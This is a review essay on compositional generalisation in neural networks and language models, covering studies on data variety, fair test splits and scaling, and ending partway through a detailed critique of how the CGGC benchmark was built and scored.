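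Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, tested whether writing out intermediate steps helps models whose whole training set is known. They made six functions that each replace every letter with another according to a fixed table, and chained two to six of them together. They trained small transformers on 80% of the possible chains and tested them on the rest. Models trained to give only the final output got none of the new chains right, at any length, while models trained to write out the result after each function were nearly perfect.

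With more varied functions, such as sorting letters or picking the most frequent one, the models that gave only the final output also seemed to compose, often with 70% accuracy or more. But Pruthi and colleagues found that many of the new chains were equivalent to chains in the training set. For example, sorting a string and then taking its most frequent letter gives the same result as taking that letter first and then sorting, so a model that has learned one order can produce the right output for the other. Accuracy fell to almost zero when none of the test chains had an equivalent in the training set, and rose to roughly 80% when all of them did. Pruthi and colleagues therefore propose to call a combination unseen only if it does something that no training combination does.

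This result strengthens the case for working in steps and weakens many older claims of success without them. But the step-by-step models did well only on chains close in length to those in training and badly on others, and their accuracy fell steadily as functions in the test moved to positions where they had seldom appeared in training.

### More data, larger models and more varied combinations

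*-CFQ* (2020) used a benchmark of questions that a model must translate into database queries, and found that more training data kept helping but that new combinations remained difficult at every training set size. Many researchers had expected scale to solve this problem. Studies since 2025 suggest that the content of the extra data matters a great deal.

The clearest negative result concerns images. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) trained networks to name two properties of a picture, such as the colour of a digit and the digit itself. In one experiment each property had three possible values, and the network saw only three of the nine combinations. Quadrupling the number of training images barely helped, and accuracy stayed 60 to 80 percentage points lower on unseen combinations than on familiar ones. This is unsurprising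 because each colour always came with the same digit in training, so the network could identify the digit from its colour, and more images of the same kind would not correct that.

Accuracy on unseen combinations improved when the training images covered more of the possible combinations. It was no better than guessing when they covered less than a tenth, reached 60–80% when they covered between a quarter and three quarters, and passed 90% on most of the data sets when they covered more. Vision models with large-scale pretraining did better than networks trained from scratch, but they also needed varied combinations to generalise reliably.

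Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, seem to conclude the opposite. They built artificial tasks by combining a few modules from a larger set. Choosing six modules out of 32, for example, gives 906,192 combinations. They trained simple networks on some combinations and tested them on the others. Generalisation improved with more training tasks and with larger networks, even in families of tasks where they held out at least 99% of the combinations.

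The two studies are compatible because they added different kinds of data. Uselis and colleagues added more pictures of the same combinations, whereas Redhardt and colleagues added new combinations. Their findings on the share of combinations required also conflict less than they seem to, because Redhardt and colleagues found that the number of training tasks a network needs grows much more slowly than the total number of tasks. So a network may need most of a small grid of colours and digits but only a tiny part of a very large set.

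Redhardt and colleagues also find that the training data must include every module, and that no group of modules may occur only with one another. Modules that occurred rarely reduced generalisation, while a few very common ones did no harm. The researchers also prove that a network can approximate all the combinations with a number of neurons that grows only in proportion to the number of modules, while memorising them would take exponentially more. The proof does not show that training will find such a network.

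Real data probably meet these conditions unevenly. Uselis and colleagues found that many plausible pairs, such as "melted apple", appear rarely or never in LAION-400M, a collection of some 400 million captioned images. Text is likely to have similar gaps.

Several studies from 2026 test these ideas more directly on language or with larger models. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026), the closest to the older benchmarks, attributes the poor results of transformers on new sentence structures mainly to a lack of linguistic variety in the training set, not to the transformer design or to scale. *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026) gave Qwen3-8B, an open language model, between 0 and 250 solved examples of two-step combinations and counted a new problem as solved if any of 64 attempts was right. The share of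 new problems solved rose from 0% with no examples to 33.6% with 250. With 250 examples, a model half the size scored 29.6% and one four times the size scored 36.6%, so the number of examples mattered far more than the size of the model.

The model solved problems from 139 of 427 different pairs of operations, too many for it to have memorised the pairs, but it never solved one whose outer operation was "crop". The measure is generous, because a model with a 1% chance of success on each attempt would solve a problem within 64 independent attempts about 47% of the time.

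*CompoWorld* (2026) studies agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. Two copies of a model were each trained on 1,000 recorded task runs, one on runs from single software environments and the other on runs from environments joined together. The second copy did better in all four comparisons, scoring 33.33 against 12.83 on AutomationBench. Training on single environments sometimes made the model slightly worse than before. The combined runs were also richer and more complex, so the gain may not come only from practice in combining. The same doubt applies to attempts to teach combination by reinforcement learning on parts and wholes.

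The results in *COGITAO* (Taoudi-Benchekroun, Troyan and colleagues, 2026) do not fit this view. The researchers trained several kinds of network to apply operations to shapes on a grid, such as rotating or moving them. The training data included every operation, and the networks learned the sequences they were trained on well, but they consistently failed on new pairs and on sequences of three. Larger versions did not do much better. These networks had only about a million parameters, but the researchers report similar failures when they gave the tasks to frontier language models as examples in a prompt.

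### The argument from achievement

Many people find the recent achievements of AI models more persuasive than any of these experiments. In 2026, models proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. A model cannot copy a proof that nobody has written. Proofs consist largely of definitions, earlier results and methods that the field already knows, but the steps have to fit together, and a single invalid one can ruin the proof. It is hard to picture how a model could find such a proof without combining known ideas in a new way. Redhardt and colleagues argue more generally that the abilities of large networks suggest they capture compositional structure, since the number of combinations grows exponentially and no training set could contain them all.

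A sceptic can reply that such feats do not separate composition from search and recall. If a system makes thousands of attempts at a proof and keeps the one that passes a check, this shows that the model can occasionally produce a right combination, but not that it does so reliably. The model may also have recalled the key idea from a paper in a neighbouring field that nobody had connected with the problem. Recall is hard to rule out because most of the training data is unknown. The equivalent chains that Pruthi and colleagues found make this harder still, since a sequence of steps may look new but be equivalent to a familiar one.

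Search alone is a weak explanation, however. A proof with 50 steps and ten candidates for each would have 10^50 possible sequences, far too many to try blindly, so the model has to propose promising combinations much more often than chance would. Recall of a method from another field does not explain the proof either, because someone still has to fit the method to the new problem. If the model joined known techniques in a new way, as a sceptic might say, then it generalised compositionally.

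The proofs are therefore strong evidence against the claim that models can only reproduce fragments close to their training data. They are much weaker evidence about reliability, because nobody chose which parts the model knew or recorded how it did on similar problems of the same difficulty. A model could prove a famous theorem and still have gaps like those that Goodale and Mascarenhas found in Lake and Baroni's network.

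## The view that common tests measure something else

Sceptics rely on low test scores and supporters of composition rely on high ones, but other researchers doubt that either is strong evidence about composition. A model can fail a test for reasons unrelated to composition, or pass it without composing anything. Most of these criticisms concern the design of particular tests, so they apply to some benchmarks more than others.

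### Whether the training data settle the answer

A failure counts against a learner only if the training data contained enough information to work out the right answer. *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference* (Geiger, Cases and colleagues, 2019) formally defines this condition. It describes a problem as a tree of small functions, as in arithmetic, where each operation works on the results of the operations below it. It then defines a simple learner that only stores, for every function in the tree, each input it has seen and the matching output. The training set is fair if this lookup table can solve the whole test.

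Their example uses logical sentences of the form "A implies B", where A and B are each true or false and B may have "not" in front of it. That makes eight sentences, and four of them are enough for training:

| Training sentence | Value of the second part | What the learner stores about "implies" |
|---|---|---|
| true implies false | false | true, false → false |
| true implies not false | true | true, true → true |
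| false implies not true | false | false, false → true |
| false implies true | true | false, true → true |

The learner has now seen "not" applied to both values and "implies" applied to all four pairs, so it can evaluate a new sentence such as "true implies not true". This sentence is false because "not true" is false and "true implies false" is false. If the third training sentence were missing, the data would not show what "implies" gives for two false parts, and a wrong answer could not be blamed on the learner.

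Networks can still do badly on a fair test. Geiger and colleagues built one that required a network to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The sentences contained words such as "every", "no" and "not". After training on 500,000 pairs, four standard networks scored between 47% and 54%, against about 33% for guessing. Two networks whose structure followed the tree scored 80% and 90%, and the lookup table answered every pair correctly. These are small networks from 2019, but missing information does not explain their failures.

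COGS is a more doubtful case. In its training sentences, phrases like "the cake on the plate" occur only as objects, but some test sentences use them as subjects, as in "The pizza in the oven burned." *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* reports that Jabbar, Condoravdi and Potts (2025), in *Distinguishing Fair from Unfair Compositional Generalization Tasks*, argue that this is not a well-posed test. They reason that all simple noun phrases in COGS translate into the same pattern, so a network that has seen "the cake" as a subject has the information to handle "the hedgehog" as one. A phrase with a preposition translates into a longer pattern that relates two things, and no training sentence has a subject of that kind. By this criterion, a test can fairly put a new word in a familiar position, but not a new structure.

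*Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* argues that the criterion is too strict, because it guarantees that a task can be solved but a task that fails it may still be solvable. For example, people readily understand a sentence whose subject is a long clause about a hedgehog that ate a cake and went to sleep in its burrow, although they have probably never met a subject with exactly that structure.

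The researchers also tested this by keeping subjects like "the pizza in the oven" out of the training data and adding other kinds of noun phrase instead. Each row of the table includes the additions from the rows above it.

| Training sentences | Accuracy on the new subjects (%) |
|---|---|
| Original kinds of phrase, with more sentences | 1.7 |
| + "a dog eating a bone" as subject | 6.2 |
| + the same kind of phrase as object | 16.8 |
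| + adjectives | 26.0 |
| + relative clauses, as in "a mouse that walked" | 55.4 |
| + plurals | 69.3 |
| + more verb tenses | 73.3 |
| + two invented kinds of phrase | 92.4 |

The lookup table would fail in every row, yet the transformer eventually got most of the items right, probably because several kinds of noun phrase now appeared as both subject and object, which showed that noun phrases are interchangeable. Verb tenses, which add no new noun phrases, made little difference. Scores in the middle rows varied widely between training runs, but the overall rise is far too large to be chance.

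The same thing happened with single words in SCAN. Networks got 3% of the "jump" combinations right with ten invented verbs added to the training commands and 93% with ninety, although the training sets were about the same size. So the original failures on SCAN and COGS came largely from training data with too little variety. The researchers do not conclude that variety would make transformers perfectly systematic, since accuracy usually levelled off below 100%.

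### How compositional language is

SCAN commands work like arithmetic, where 3 + 5 is 8 wherever it occurs, but much of ordinary language does not work this way. In *The Paradox of the Compositionality of Natural Language*, Dankers, Bruni and Hupkes (2021) give the example of "dates", which has to be translated differently in a sentence about fruit than in one about a wedding. An idiom such as "raining cats and dogs" has a meaning that its words do not supply. Good translation needs both what Dankers and colleagues call local processing, where the meaning of a phrase depends only on its own parts, and global processing, where it also depends on the rest of the sentence.

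In one study, researchers trained transformers to translate English into Dutch on up to 69 million sentence pairs. Because a sentence can have several correct translations, they measured consistency instead of accuracy. In one test they joined two sentences with "and", changed a noun in the first, and checked whether the translation of the second stayed the same. In another they swapped synonyms, such as "doughnut" and "donut". The translations often changed in places that had nothing to do with the edit.

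By a strict local standard, each of these changes is a failure. Dankers and colleagues examined 900 of the inconsistent pairs by hand. In the tests that recombined parts of sentences, 40% of the inconsistencies involved a translation error, 38% were rephrasings of equal quality, 16% reflected an ambiguity in the English, and 6% were differences in formatting. Counting all of these inconsistencies as failures to compose would therefore have been wrong in most cases.

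The models also made the opposite mistake. Early in training they translated idioms word by word, using the Dutch word for the organ in "by heart". They learned the Dutch idiom, which means "from the head", only later. When the researchers surrounded idioms with random words, the models translated nearly all of them literally. Models would score well on a purely local test by translating idioms this way.

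Even so, 40% of the inconsistencies were errors, which is a high rate, and some were bizarre. One model occasionally turned the king's doughnut into a donkey. Dankers and colleagues also looked for reasons why a change from British to American spelling might justify a rephrasing and found none. Their results show that strict recombination is the wrong standard for natural language, but also that these models varied their translations without good reason. The models are translation systems from 2021, so we can infer little about current language models from their error rates. The scoring problem applies to any test with open-ended answers, including the sentences that models write for CGGC.

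### How the choice of split affects the result

Even in an artificial language with strict rules, a researcher has to decide which combinations to hold back from training. *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (2019) proposes keeping the parts equally common in training and test while making the combinations as different as possible. If the training questions include "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", the test can include "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?" and "Who produced Inception?". The difference between the two sets of combinations is called compound divergence and is measured from 0 to 1. On the paper's own benchmark, accuracy fell as compound divergence rose, which suggested that it reflects how hard it is to combine the parts.

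In the SCAN experiments with invented verbs and structures, accuracy rose with compound divergence instead of falling. The test set stayed fixed while the training data became more varied, which made the two sets less alike and so raised the divergence. The same compound divergence can therefore result from a harder test or a more helpful training set.

Sun, Williams and Hupkes (2023), in *The Validity of Evaluation Results*, checked whether different tests of composition rank models the same way. They ran six kinds of model on 18 splits of four data sets, including SCAN and COGS. Their measure of agreement is 1 if two splits rank the models identically, 0 if the rankings are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. The average was 0.22, and only 10 of the 153 pairs of splits passed 0.7, the threshold for high agreement.

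Results for the pretrained models T5 and BART show how much the choice of test can matter. On the generalisation items of COGS, T5 scored 82.9% and BART 78.6%. On the SCAN "jump" items, T5 scored 95.0% and BART 0.4%. A researcher who used only SCAN would conclude that T5 composes and BART does not.

Some of this disagreement is noise. Repeating a test with new random starting points gave an average agreement of only 0.76, and on several SCAN splits most models scored so close to zero that their order meant little. Sun and colleagues found that the source of the data predicted the ranking of models better than the ability that the split was meant to test, such as systematicity or productivity. Among the four data sets, splits of data written by people agreed with each other much better (0.54) than splits of data generated by rules (0.22).

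Researchers cannot be sure that their test material was absent from a language model's training data. Subjects like "the pizza in the oven" are new to a network trained only on COGS, but they are common in English, and pretrained models had no trouble with them in the experiments by Jabbar and colleagues. High scores on everyday material therefore need more caution than low ones, because earlier exposure could explain a success but not a failure.

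### Having the model write the rule

Xu, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs*, call this problem combination leakage and propose a test that does not split the data. They show the model the complete data and have it write a program that generates them. The score depends on whether the program uses the way the data are built from parts.

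In their task, each input is a string of four letters and each output is a four-by-four grid of dots and asterisks. Each position in the string can hold one of two letters, which makes 16 strings, and the letter there determines four of the grid's 16 cells. A program that uses this structure needs only eight entries, each with a letter and its four cell values, for a total of 8 × 5 = 40 items. A program that uses no structure must list every string with its whole grid, which takes 16 × 20 = 320 items. The score is 100 × (320 − L) / 280, with negative results counted as 0, where L is the number of items in the model's program plus 20 for every string it gets wrong.

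Xu and colleagues varied which cells each letter controlled. The table gives average scores for five of the 11 models they tested.

| Model | A row | A two-by-two block | A column | Four random cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 95.7 | 57.1 | 27.3 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 92.9 | 43.0 | 30.4 | 10.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.8 | 7.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.7 | 47.6 | 14.7 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

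The structure is equally simple in every column, and the data always contain enough information to find it. The models found it mainly when each letter controlled a row, which is also a continuous stretch of the text they read. With random cells, o3-mini's programs made almost no mistakes, but they used about 318 items, which means they just listed the answers. These models are from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores themselves are probably out of date.

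The method makes a model's hypothesis visible, but it may not measure the same ability as an ordinary test. Xu and colleagues also gave some models eight of the 16 pairs and had them produce the missing grids. When letters controlled blocks, DeepSeek-V3.2 in its reasoning mode got 86.7% of the answers right, while its programs scored 1.9. Across models, the two measures were not significantly correlated. A model may be able to use a regularity without writing it as a short program, much as people speak grammatically without being able to state the rules. A model may also score low because it prefers the safe option, since a program that lists all 16 answers is still correct.

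Lack of programming skill does not seem to explain the low scores. When Xu and colleagues explained the rules in plain language, the four models they checked wrote correct programs at least 98% of the time. The study is weaker in how it converts programs into item counts, because it relies on hand-made rules that may not work for more complex tasks.

### Tests that supply the combination

Items in SCAN and COGS specify the parts to combine, so Qi and colleagues built TranSGrid, a task in which the model must find the combination itself. The model receives two six-by-six boards of digits and must write a sequence of actions that turns the first into the second. The ten types of action shift a row or column along its own length, swap it with a neighbour, or rotate a two-by-two block. Any sequence that produces the target counts as correct.

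The difficulty comes from actions that hide one another's effects. For example, a player might shift a row to the left, rotate a block that overlaps it, and shift the row back. Only four cells have changed, and the final board doesn't show that the row moved. Qi and colleagues defined 12 such combinations of three to five actions and built many of the test items from them.

They trained seven transformers, the largest with 88 million parameters, on 30 million items whose known solutions had one to nine actions. They then compared TranSGrid with an ordinary test set generated the same way as the training data. The table shows the largest model's results, first when it gave a single answer and then when it gave eight candidates, any of which could count as correct.

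| Test | One answer (%) | Any of eight (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary new items | 79.6 | 80.2 |
| TranSGrid | 55.3 | 61.6 |
| Hardest third of TranSGrid | 15.8 | 21.3 |
| Actions confined to separate parts of the board | 78.4 | 79.9 |
| All actions but the last supplied | 65.3 | 78.4 |

The hardest third consists of items with nine to 12 actions, so its low score is partly a failure of productivity. But the model also solved only 54.3% of the items with five to eight actions, which were within the range it had trained on. Length alone does not explain the gap, so a test that only lengthens its items would miss part of the problem.

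In the last two rows, Qi and colleagues simplified the task in ways they consider typical of older benchmarks. Keeping the actions apart removed nearly all of the gap, even though the number of actions stayed the same, which is strong evidence that interaction between the actions made TranSGrid hard. Supplying all but the last action closed the gap only when the model had eight attempts. This second change also imitates SCAN only loosely, because SCAN requires the model to write the whole answer, while here it had to find one action out of 86 possible moves.

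The networks may have scored low on TranSGrid partly because they met few cancelling combinations in training. Unlike the ordinary items, TranSGrid did not come from the generator that produced the training data. The networks also had to write the solution without working out the boards in between, although writing out intermediate results made a large difference for the small transformers that Pruthi and colleagues trained.

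These networks learned this one task from scratch and are not language models. GPT-3 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the largest of them. Qi and colleagues therefore show that a network can do well on a SCAN-style task and still be poor at finding combinations, but they do not show that today's language models have this weakness.

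## The CGGC benchmark: how it was built and what it found

Whereas Qi and colleagues trained small networks from scratch on an artificial puzzle, Fu and Frank tested existing language models on everyday English. They built CGGC by combining CommonGen, a collection of sentences, with the knowledge graph ConceptNet. How they combined the two affects what a score on the benchmark means.

### The sentences

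*CommonGen* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) introduced a task in which a model receives three to five everyday nouns and verbs, such as dog, frisbee, catch and throw, and writes a sentence that uses all of them to describe a common scene. "A man throws a frisbee and his dog catches it" is a good answer. "A dog throws a frisbee" is grammatical but implausible, and the models of the time wrote such sentences.

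Lin and colleagues drew their concept sets from photo and video captions because captions describe everyday scenes, whereas a random set such as apple, fold and rope may not fit into any sensible sentence. Sampling sets by frequency produced a skewed collection, so they favoured sets that occur in many varied captions and gave less weight to those with very common concepts. The resulting dataset has 35,141 concept sets and about 79,000 sentences.

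In CommonGen's training data, the captions themselves serve as references, the sentences against which researchers compare a model's answer. For the development and test data, Lin and colleagues paid crowd workers to write new sentences, because pretrained models might have seen the captions. They also made sure that no two concepts from the same test concept set occur together in training. For example, one test concept set contains pear, basket, pick, put and tree, and no training concept set contains both "pick" and "basket". CommonGen therefore tests models on new pairs of words, while CGGC tests them on new combinations of relation types.

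CGGC's main measure, coverage, also comes from CommonGen. It is the average percentage of the required concepts that appear in the generated sentence, ignoring inflection, so "wagging" counts as "wag". On CommonGen's test set, human sentences covered 99.33% of the concepts. BART, the best model on this measure after fine-tuning, covered 97.35%, and GPT-2 covered 79.09%. Coverage does not measure whether a sentence makes sense. One network, designed to include every required word, covered 94.51%, but when judges compared the sentences of six models, they ranked its sentence first only 3.2% of the time.

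Fu and Frank used only CommonGen's training and development sets, because its test references are not public. Most references in CGGC are therefore captions, the kind of text that Lin and colleagues suspected pretrained models had seen.

### From a sentence to a graph

Fu and Frank count 34 relation types in ConceptNet and reduce them to 13: IsA, HasA, HasProperty, AtLocation, UsedFor, CapableOf, ReceivesAction, Causes, HasSubevent, HasPrerequisite, CausesDesire, MotivatedByGoal and Desires. They drop rare types such as SymbolOf and merge some others, turning InstanceOf and MannerOf into IsA, and PartOf into HasA. Changing PartOf to HasA requires swapping the two ends of the link, because a wheel is part of a car but the car has the wheel. Fu and Frank do not say whether they swapped them.

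Their list also lacks RelatedTo, which means only that two concepts are connected in some way. Lin and colleagues found that about three quarters of the direct links between CommonGen concepts belong to a general group that includes RelatedTo, Synonym and IsA. Fu and Frank keep only IsA from that group. Two concepts from the same set therefore often have no direct link, and Fu and Frank have to connect them through other concepts.

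They do this with a method that Plenz, Opitz and colleagues (2023) developed in *Similarity-weighted Construction of Contextualized Commonsense Knowledge Graphs for Knowledge-intense Argumentation Tasks* to connect the premise of an argument with its conclusion. The method searches for a path whose links resemble the text, because taking the path with the fewest links does not work well. Plenz and colleagues count about 100 equally short paths between "person" and "work" in ConceptNet, and many of them may be irrelevant to the text.

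CGGC weights each triple by how closely it matches the reference sentence. A template first turns the triple into a short sentence, so that (tail, UsedFor, wag) becomes "Tail is used for wag". SBERT, a neural network, then converts this sentence and the reference into lists of numbers. The cosine similarity of the two lists ranges from −1 to 1, and is close to 1 if the sentences have similar meanings and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Each link in the graph gets the weight (1 − cos) / 2, which ranges from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for the worst. This conversion is needed because the next step uses Dijkstra's algorithm to find the path with the lowest total weight, and the algorithm requires weights that are never negative.

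This example uses the reference "He puts a cheese pizza in an oven" and assumes that the graph has three routes from cheese to oven. The cosines in this table are invented.

| Route | Cosine of each link | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| cheese – oven | 0.2 | 0.40 |
| cheese – pizza – oven | 0.6, 0.7 | 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.35 |
| cheese – fridge – kitchen – oven | 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 | 0.45 + 0.40 + 0.25 = 1.10 |

Dijkstra's algorithm always extends the shortest route found so far. Starting from cheese, it reaches pizza at a distance of 0.20, the oven by the direct link at 0.40, and the fridge at 0.45. Pizza is nearest, so it continues from there and finds a shorter route to the oven, at 0.35. The oven is now the nearest unvisited node, so the search stops there without exploring links from the fridge. In general, two links with cosines a and b beat a direct link with cosine c when a + b is greater than 1 +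 c. Here a + b is 1.3 and 1 + c is 1.2. The rule favours routes with fewer links unless the detour fits the sentence much better.

The search ignores the direction of the links, as in Plenz and colleagues' work. Otherwise it could not get from cheese to oven in this example, because both links start at pizza. Fu and Frank repeat the search for every pair of concepts in the set and combine the lowest-weight paths into one graph.

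Because the reference sentence determines the costs, two references for the same concepts can produce different graphs. The graph in the prompt also gives some information about the answer, since the method picked links to resemble the reference. The model gets this help in both test conditions.

### How good the graphs are

Two annotators checked the graphs of 50 items, judging whether a reader could infer each triple's relation from the reference sentence. They agreed with each other 96% of the time, and 91% of the triples passed. This pass rate is good for an automatic method, but the average graph has 7.73 triples. If the faulty triples were spread at random, only about half of the graphs would have none.

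The graphs are also much larger than the pizza example suggests. They have 9.07 concepts and 4.63 relation types on average, and even items with only three required concepts have graphs averaging 8.31 concepts. The path search adds about six concepts to a graph, but the reference sentences rarely use them. A reference contains on average 2.87 words besides the required concepts and function words, and 2.82 of these do not appear in the graph.

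It is also odd that CGGC's graphs average 1.34 fewer links than concepts, because a connected graph can have at most one fewer. Nine concepts, for example, need at least eight links. Either some of the graphs consist of separate pieces, or Fu and Frank counted concepts and links in different ways.

### Combination labels

Each item's label lists the relation types needed to write the sentence, which are AtLocation and HasA for the pizza item. Fu and Frank kept only labels with at least two relation types and at least five items, which left 468 labels and 26,819 concept sets. The 13 relation types allow 8,178 combinations of two or more, so the benchmark covers a small share of them. Almost three quarters of the concept sets contain three concepts, and the rest contain four or five.

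Fu and Frank label each of their 5,739 test items by the way two relations connect three concepts, but the items' graphs contain between 4.4 and 4.7 relation types on average. The label probably describes the graph after pruning, since the data they released include the full graph, the links removed by pruning, the pruned graph and the label for each reference. Plenz and colleagues' pruning method deletes the concepts least similar to the text unless they are endpoints or are needed to keep the graph connected. Fu and Frank don't say which version of the graph the models received, although their sample prompt contains only the two links in the label.

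### The test

Of the 26,819 concept sets, Fu and Frank reserved 7,500 for a separate model that checks the answers. They used 11,591 as a supply of demonstrations and 7,728 as test items. No model received any training on the task. Each prompt contained four demonstrations followed by the test item, in roughly this form:

```
Write a natural sentence from the concepts and their graph.

concepts: tail, dog, wag
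graph: dog HasA tail, tail UsedFor wag
sentence: The dog is wagging his tail.

(three more demonstrations)

concepts: oven, cheese, pizza
graph: pizza HasA cheese, pizza AtLocation oven
sentence:
```

In the out-of-distribution version, the demonstrations show the test item's relation types only in other combinations. In the in-distribution version, all four demonstrations have the same label as the test item. Fu and Frank's example of such a demonstration is "He puts a cup of tea on the table", which combines AtLocation and HasA and is also worded almost the same as the target. The gap is the score with in-distribution demonstrations minus the score with out-of-distribution ones.

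The CGGC paper tested seven open models with six or seven billion parameters each: GPT-J, and the basic and instruction-trained versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Falcon. It tested GPT-4o, a much larger model from OpenAI, on only 100 random items because of the cost.

### The scores

Fu and Frank report eight scores. Five (two versions each of ROUGE and BLEU, and METEOR) mainly measure how many words or word sequences an answer shares with the references. CIDEr and SPICE, developed for image captions, are meant to compare content. SPICE uses a sentence's grammatical structure to identify the scene it describes. The eighth score is coverage, which the table gives alongside SPICE. "Chat" marks the instruction-trained versions, and the relative drop is the gap as a percentage of the in-distribution score.

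| Model | Coverage, in-distribution | Coverage, out-of-distribution | Gap | Relative drop (%) | SPICE, in-distribution | SPICE, out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 71.79 | 67.75 | 4.04 | 5.6 | 24.3 | 22.8 |
| Llama 2-chat | 70.42 | 65.64 | 4.78 | 6.8 | 24.0 | 21.2 |
| Mistral | 69.92 | 59.88 | 10.04 | 14.4 | 24.5 | 21.0 |
| Mistral-chat | 71.89 | 55.72 | 16.17 | 22.5 | 23.5 | 19.1 |
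| Falcon | 64.06 | 55.21 | 8.85 | 13.8 | 22.1 | 19.1 |
| Falcon-chat | 60.22 | 50.55 | 9.67 | 16.1 | 20.1 | 17.4 |
| GPT-J | 52.20 | 43.71 | 8.49 | 16.3 | 19.0 | 16.6 |
| GPT-4o (100 items) | 97.68 | 95.17 | 2.51 | 2.6 | 37.7 | 35.5 |

Every model did worse on all eight measures when the demonstrations were out-of-distribution. Llama 2 and Mistral-chat both scored about 72% with in-distribution demonstrations, but Llama 2 lost 4 points with out-of-distribution ones and Mistral-chat lost 16. Fu and Frank conclude that the models still lack compositional generalisation to some extent. The qualification is fair, because performance did not collapse as it did for Lake and Baroni's networks on "jump".

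The size of the gap depends on whether it is measured in absolute or relative terms. GPT-J has a smaller absolute gap than Mistral (8.49 against 10.04 points) but a larger relative drop, because it started lower. Fu and Frank describe GPT-J as a weak writer that generalises comparatively well, but the relative figures for coverage do not support that. GPT-4o looks best on both measures, but the share of concepts it left out doubled, from 2.3% to 4.8%. With 100 items of three to five concepts each, that is an increase from about eight omitted concepts to about 16, so the estimate of GPT-4o's gap is based on very few errors.

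Scores for shared word sequences fell much more steeply in relative terms. Llama 2's score on BLEU-4, which counts shared sequences of up to four words, fell by over a third, from 9.0 to 5.8, while its coverage dropped by only 6%. These scores are low throughout because a sensible sentence can differ completely from the reference sentence. Even GPT-4o, which covered nearly all the concepts, reached only 10.7.

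Instruction training had no consistent effect on the gap. The base version of Llama 2 had a smaller gap than the chat version on seven of the eight measures. Mistral's chat version had a smaller gap than its base version on five, but the chat version's gap on coverage was by far the largest in the study.

### What human raters thought

Automatic scores can't measure whether a sentence makes sense, so Fu and Frank had two annotators rate 400 sentences, 50 from each of four models under each condition. The annotators scored each sentence from 1 to 3 on fluency, plausibility, meaningful use of the concepts, and overall quality.

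| Model | Fluency | Plausibility | Use of concepts | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 2.39 → 1.96 | 2.43 → 1.61 | 2.29 → 2.02 | 2.22 → 1.95 |
| Llama 2-chat | 2.18 → 1.88 | 2.41 → 1.93 | 2.32 → 1.87 | 2.14 → 1.99 |
| Mistral | 2.20 → 2.02 | 2.20 → 2.00 | 2.28 → 1.90 | 2.10 → 1.80 |
| GPT-4o | 2.54 → 2.26 | 2.56 → 2.24 | 2.94 → 2.80 | 2.62 → 2.46 |

Each cell gives the in-distribution rating, then the out-of-distribution one. All 16 ratings were lower out of distribution, which is unlikely to be chance. The individual drops are less certain. With 50 sentences per group and a three-point scale, a difference of about 0.15, such as the overall drop for Llama 2-chat or GPT-4o, could easily arise by chance.

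Llama 2 had the smallest coverage gap of the open models, but its plausibility rating fell by 0.82 points, the largest drop of any model and more than half the distance from its in-distribution rating to the bottom of the scale. With out-of-distribution demonstrations, it still included most of the concepts but wrote less believable sentences about them, a decline that coverage does not measure.

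Fluency also fell for every model, although a sentence can be fluent without expressing any of the relations in the graph. The overall ratings are somewhat imprecise. For example, Llama 2-chat's overall out-of-distribution rating of 1.99 is higher than its ratings for fluency, plausibility and use of concepts, even though annotators were supposed to consider all three when giving it.

### Checking whether the answers use the relations

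A model could write a good sentence about a pizza, some cheese and an oven without using the graph. Fu and Frank tried to exclude such cases with a verification model, a copy of Llama 2 with an added classification layer that takes two concepts and a sentence and predicts the relation between the concepts. For pizza, oven and "He puts a cheese pizza in an oven", it should predict AtLocation. Fu and Frank trained it on 6,375 of the 7,500 concept sets they had reserved, and it was right 90.21% of the time on the other 1,125. They kept only the answers for which the classifier confirmed every required relation. This removed an average of 44.74% of the answers under the in-distribution condition and 44.81% under the other condition.

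The share of discarded answers ranges only from 44.18% to 45.43% across the seven open models and both conditions, even though the models differ greatly in how many concepts they include. GPT-J covered 44% of the concepts out-of-distribution, while Llama 2 covered 72% in-distribution. An answer that leaves out the oven cannot express where the pizza is, so a filter that depended on the sentences should have discarded far more of GPT-J's answers. The most likely explanation is that the classifier relies mainly on the two concepts, since anyone who knows what pizzas and ovens are can guess AtLocation without a sentence.

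Coverage raises the same doubt. If the published scores include only answers that passed the filter, each answer should express all the required relations. But GPT-J's out-of-distribution answers contain fewer than half of the concepts. For an item with three concepts, that is about 1.3 per sentence, and a sentence that mentions only one concept can't express a relation between two. Either the filter passed many answers that lack the relations, or the scores include answers it rejected.

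The classifier's mistakes would also have removed some good answers. If its accuracy of 90.21% applies to each relation separately, it would wrongly reject about 19% of correct sentences with two relations to check, and about 38% of those with 4.6 relations. So the filter's results are equally weak evidence that the models used the graph and that they ignored it in 45% of cases.

### Which graphs were harder

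To find out why models failed, Fu and Frank analysed Llama 2's answers in more detail, using three runs for each analysis. They first compared the three ways two links can join three concepts.

| Shape | Example | Test items | Gap in coverage | Gap in SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transitive | dog → tail → wag | 3,517 | 2.96 | 0.78 |
| Common source | pizza → cheese, pizza → oven | 1,037 | 3.06 | 1.00 |
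| Common target | oven → kitchen, fridge → kitchen | 1,185 | 4.35 | 1.51 |

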